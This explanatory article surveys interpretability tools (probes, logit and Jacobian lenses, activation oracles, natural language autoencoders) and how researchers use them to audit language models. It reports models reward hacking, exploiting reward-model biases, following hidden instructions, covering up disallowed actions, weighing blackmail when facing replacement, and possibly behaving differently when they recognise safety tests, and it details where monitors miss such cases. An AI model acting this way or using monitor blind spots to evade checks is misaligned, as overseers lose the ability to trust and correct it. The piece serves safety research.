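The same question about labels applies to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, for example by copying the answer key. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a probe made by taking the difference of means on simple, artificial coding examples. Goodfire reports that the probe works well beyond these examples and catches some cases that language models miss when they read the written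 reasoning. The probe is therefore a useful addition to a text-only monitor, but it may not replace one, since the monitor may catch cases that the probe misses. Base rates are also less of a problem here, because Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs it examined, using three open models and three benchmarks.

To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computers built to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. This is good evidence that the direction is related to cheating in general, not just to the code in the training examples. But neither passage shows the model itself cheating, so the direction might also respond when a model reads about cheating, or considers a shortcut and rejects it.

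Such a probe is still useful for choosing which of a million runs to inspect, as long as its alarms are right often enough. An alarm is weaker as an explanation of a single run, because it shows only that the activations resembled those from the cheating examples, and the resemblance could come from the subject of the text. Likewise, when one of Tsatsos's probes flags a harmless question that sounds dangerous, the alarm is no evidence that the model mistook the question for a harmful request.

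## Translating activations into plain language

A probe can detect only the property in its training labels, which is a problem when researchers don't know what to look for. According to Anthropic, an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. Researchers could have trained probes for a dozen possible causes and still missed the real one. Course notes from the Bau Lab cite the need for predefined labels as a reason to look at activations directly. Several methods now do this by translating an activation into words.

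Laboratories want such tools partly because a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on what the model represented internally when it acted, and investigators may not know in advance which property to probe for.

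### Lenses

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a blog post about GPT-2. A language model computes its logits by multiplying the last layer's activation by a fixed matrix, W_U. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

softmax(W_U · norm(h))

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally does just before this step. The result is a ranking of the tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) refines the method with a learned correction for each layer.

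The logit lens assumes that earlier layers represent a concept in the same direction as the last layer does. Suppose an activation has two numbers. At the last layer, the first is the logit for "of" and the second is the logit for "Texas". At a middle layer, the model stores Texas in the first number, and later layers swap the two numbers. A middle-layer activation of (3, 1) then represents Texas strongly, but the logit lens ranks "of" first.

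*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens to correct for such changes. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in the earlier one rises slightly. In the example, raising the first number raises the second at the end, and the reverse, so

J = [0 1; 1 0] and J · (3, 1) = (1, 3)

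which puts "Texas" first.

In a real model, the effect of a small change depends on the prompt. In the Dallas prompt, strengthening the representation of Texas might raise the logit for "Austin" more than the one for "Texas". The researchers therefore average the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts, all token positions t in them, and the same or any later position t′:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

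The lens for layer ℓ is then softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)). Over many texts, a model that represents Texas is more likely to write "Texas" eventually, so the word should rank high even when the next token is something else. Anthropic describes the lens more plainly as a way to look for what Claude could talk about if asked, whether or not it is about to.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing the representations of these words could lead the model to behave maliciously where it otherwise had not, which is evidence that the model was using them.

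In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace part of the noise to token positions that distort the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it identified intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. The invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include an independent replication of some of the original paper's findings on an open model, which gives the original lens some support.

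The basic lens can only list single tokens, so it can miss a concept whose name spans several tokens. A list also doesn't show how its words are related. For example, in a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its replies, the lens showed "reward" and "bias", but those words would fit equally well with a model that was avoiding such biases.

### Asking questions about an activation

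Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model, the one whose activations it explains. It works as follows:

1. The researcher runs the target model on a prompt and saves the activations of, say, three tokens at one layer.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, three placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
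3. While the oracle runs, software adds one saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, just after the second layer.
4. The oracle generates an answer.

The addition in step 3 is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

which first rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different layers all arrive at a similar strength.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions the target model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. This prediction task needs no human labels because the text contains the answer. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

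One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a Llama model that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. Across four such tests, the oracles matched or beat every earlier white-box method, and on three they also matched or beat the best black-box method.

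The oracles are still unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty, so the oracles often give a wrong answer rather than no answer. The researchers found that simple prompting also detected hallucinations well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answers are often vague and proposes better training conversations, stronger injected activations, and activations from several layers at once.

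### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A question can itself suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10% in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't use questions. They consist of two language models that both start as copies of the target model.

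The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation h in place of a token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, has only the target model's layers up to the one that produced h. It receives the description, without the activation or the original text, and computes a new activation, AR(z). The training signal is the reconstruction error:

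‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns to reduce this error by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reconstructions from their finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations (R² of 0.6 to 0.8). The descriptions therefore left out 20% to 40% of the variation, and the missing part might include something that matters for the model's answer.

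The descriptions don't have to be readable for the reconstruction error to be low. In some early experiments, they became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be tracking at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. They acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

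Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the explained variance only slightly. If the two models had developed a private code in which ordinary words carried hidden information, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions became more informative by using five tasks in which they knew something the activation should contain. Scores improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although some gains were small, such as Opus's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A language model that simply read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so they are better for measuring training progress than for measuring what an NLA adds.

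### Why Claude answered in Russian

The NLA was more useful for the replies in the wrong language. In five conversations that switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it. They almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not naming languages at random.

The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The word "vodka" in the prompt did not seem to be the cause, because the references to Russian began before it and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The researchers searched the training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. Such examples would teach a model to guess a user's "real" language from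 slight clues.

Here the NLA supplied a hypothesis that nobody had thought to test, and evidence from outside the NLA supported it. The researchers used the NLA in a similar way after rigging a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate method, which estimates how internal features affect the output, also found the earlier answer and showed that it outweighed the tool's result.

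Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting activations. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other endings were incoherent.

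### Looking for unspoken suspicion of a test

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that the model recognised safety tests without mentioning it in its output. This matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than in ordinary use.

One test checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

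Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't directly verify whether the model suspected it was being tested, so they checked whether signs of suspicion became more or less common when they should. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if a grading model found signs of suspicion in any of the 50 descriptions. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

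| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests or real use | More than 5% of transcripts flagged on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 2 of 50 (4%) for Anthropic's own coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from a representation of being tested | More flags when steering towards it and fewer when steering away, on all six tests |
| Original test prompts or more realistic versions | The same number of flags or fewer with the realistic versions, on all 11 tests |

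On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. For the last row, Claude rewrote the prompts, for example turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Several of the differences in that row could be due to chance.

The 5% cutoff is also weakly supported. Both flagged coding sessions were about designing tests, so the NLA may have been describing their subject. With only 50 sessions, the true rate of such flags could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test with a rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. The rate also depends on the choice of 50 tokens. If each description had a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the method would flag about 40% of harmless transcripts.

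The NLA can also miss real cases. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom included the right part of a long reply. The rates therefore don't measure how often the model believes it is in a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare tests or conditions.

### Whose knowledge is in the description

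A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so if an activation contains enough of the input text, the verbalizer could recover the text and describe that, without revealing anything the target model had worked out. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) uses "privileged" for information that researchers can get from the target model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. The paper tests two earlier methods, including the trained verbalizers that activation oracles build on.

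They first used a common benchmark of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 64% of them correctly from activations. The same Llama model averaged 64% when it received the text of the prompt and no activations. A Ministral model scored 68% from the text alone and 61% from activations.

Next, they trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and gave only this reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model, which again averaged 64%. The verbalizer could therefore have achieved its score by recovering the text, but this does not prove that it did.

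In a third experiment, Li and colleagues invented people, trained only the target model on their biographies, and had the verbalizer answer questions about these people. These are the results for country of origin with Llama.

| Facts in the biographies | Verbalizer with activations | Model with only the text |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the people's names | 72% | 36% |
| The same facts, shuffled among the people | 3% | 2% |
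| Invented people and invented countries | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizer did well only when the name made the country easy to guess. With shuffled facts, its answers matched the original countries better than they matched the countries the target model had learned. The text-only model was at a disadvantage in the first row because it often gave long replies and only the first 20 tokens counted.

Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on invented facts that the target model had never seen. A faithful verbalizer should have failed, but this one gave the "right" answer for 12% to 45% of the people, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but only the verbalizer could have supplied the invented foods and countries.

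Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with shuffled facts and their more broadly trained oracles. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with no oracle training to about 14% with the full training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had never seen the biographies, and the prompts contained only names, so most of this improvement must come from the activations. The secret-word results are similar evidence. But the fine-tuned open models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what the models could report.

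The objection also applies to the search for unspoken suspicion. An NLA could recover the gist of a prompt, recognise it as a typical test question and describe it as a test, even if the target model had made no such judgement. It would then flag real use and more realistic prompts less often, because their text is less typical of a test. Steering is better evidence, since it changes the activations while the prompt stays the same. It shows that the descriptions respond to a representation of being tested, but not how strongly the model suspects a test without steering.

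Reconstruction error does not rule out this kind of guessing. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's layers, so a good summary of the input might let it recompute much of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quoted the input word for word. But the descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and many of the training texts were longer, so the verbalizer could not have copied those in full.

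The verbalizer's own knowledge can help an investigation. The researchers had AI agents investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit 47 supposed biases in the models that score replies during training. It knew of these biases from documents about a fictional Oxford study. With an NLA, the agents could identify this cause without seeing the training data, and some NLA descriptions named the study. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the study and may have mentioned it from its own knowledge. This hardly matters for finding out what the target model learned, but it does matter for finding out whether the model represented the study while writing a particular recipe with chocolate in it.

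### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs invent things. They used Haiku 4.5 to check the descriptions' claims against the original text. Claims about a general theme, such as Korean historical records, were more often correct than claims about specific names or quotations. When a description named a source that was not in the text, the source usually still fitted the subject. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training.

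True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them damaged the reconstruction more. The difference in damage was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check important findings with other methods.

All these checks test claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about what the model suspects or intends can't be checked this way, and the verbalizer's accuracy on them may be higher or lower. The researchers also warn that the verbalizer could draw conclusions that go beyond what the activation contains. A linear probe is much less able to do this because it only computes a weighted sum.

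A probe also takes far less compute to run than an NLA, which writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing each token of a 10,000-token transcript with an NLA would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this roughly the practical limit, and apply NLAs only to selected parts of longer transcripts.
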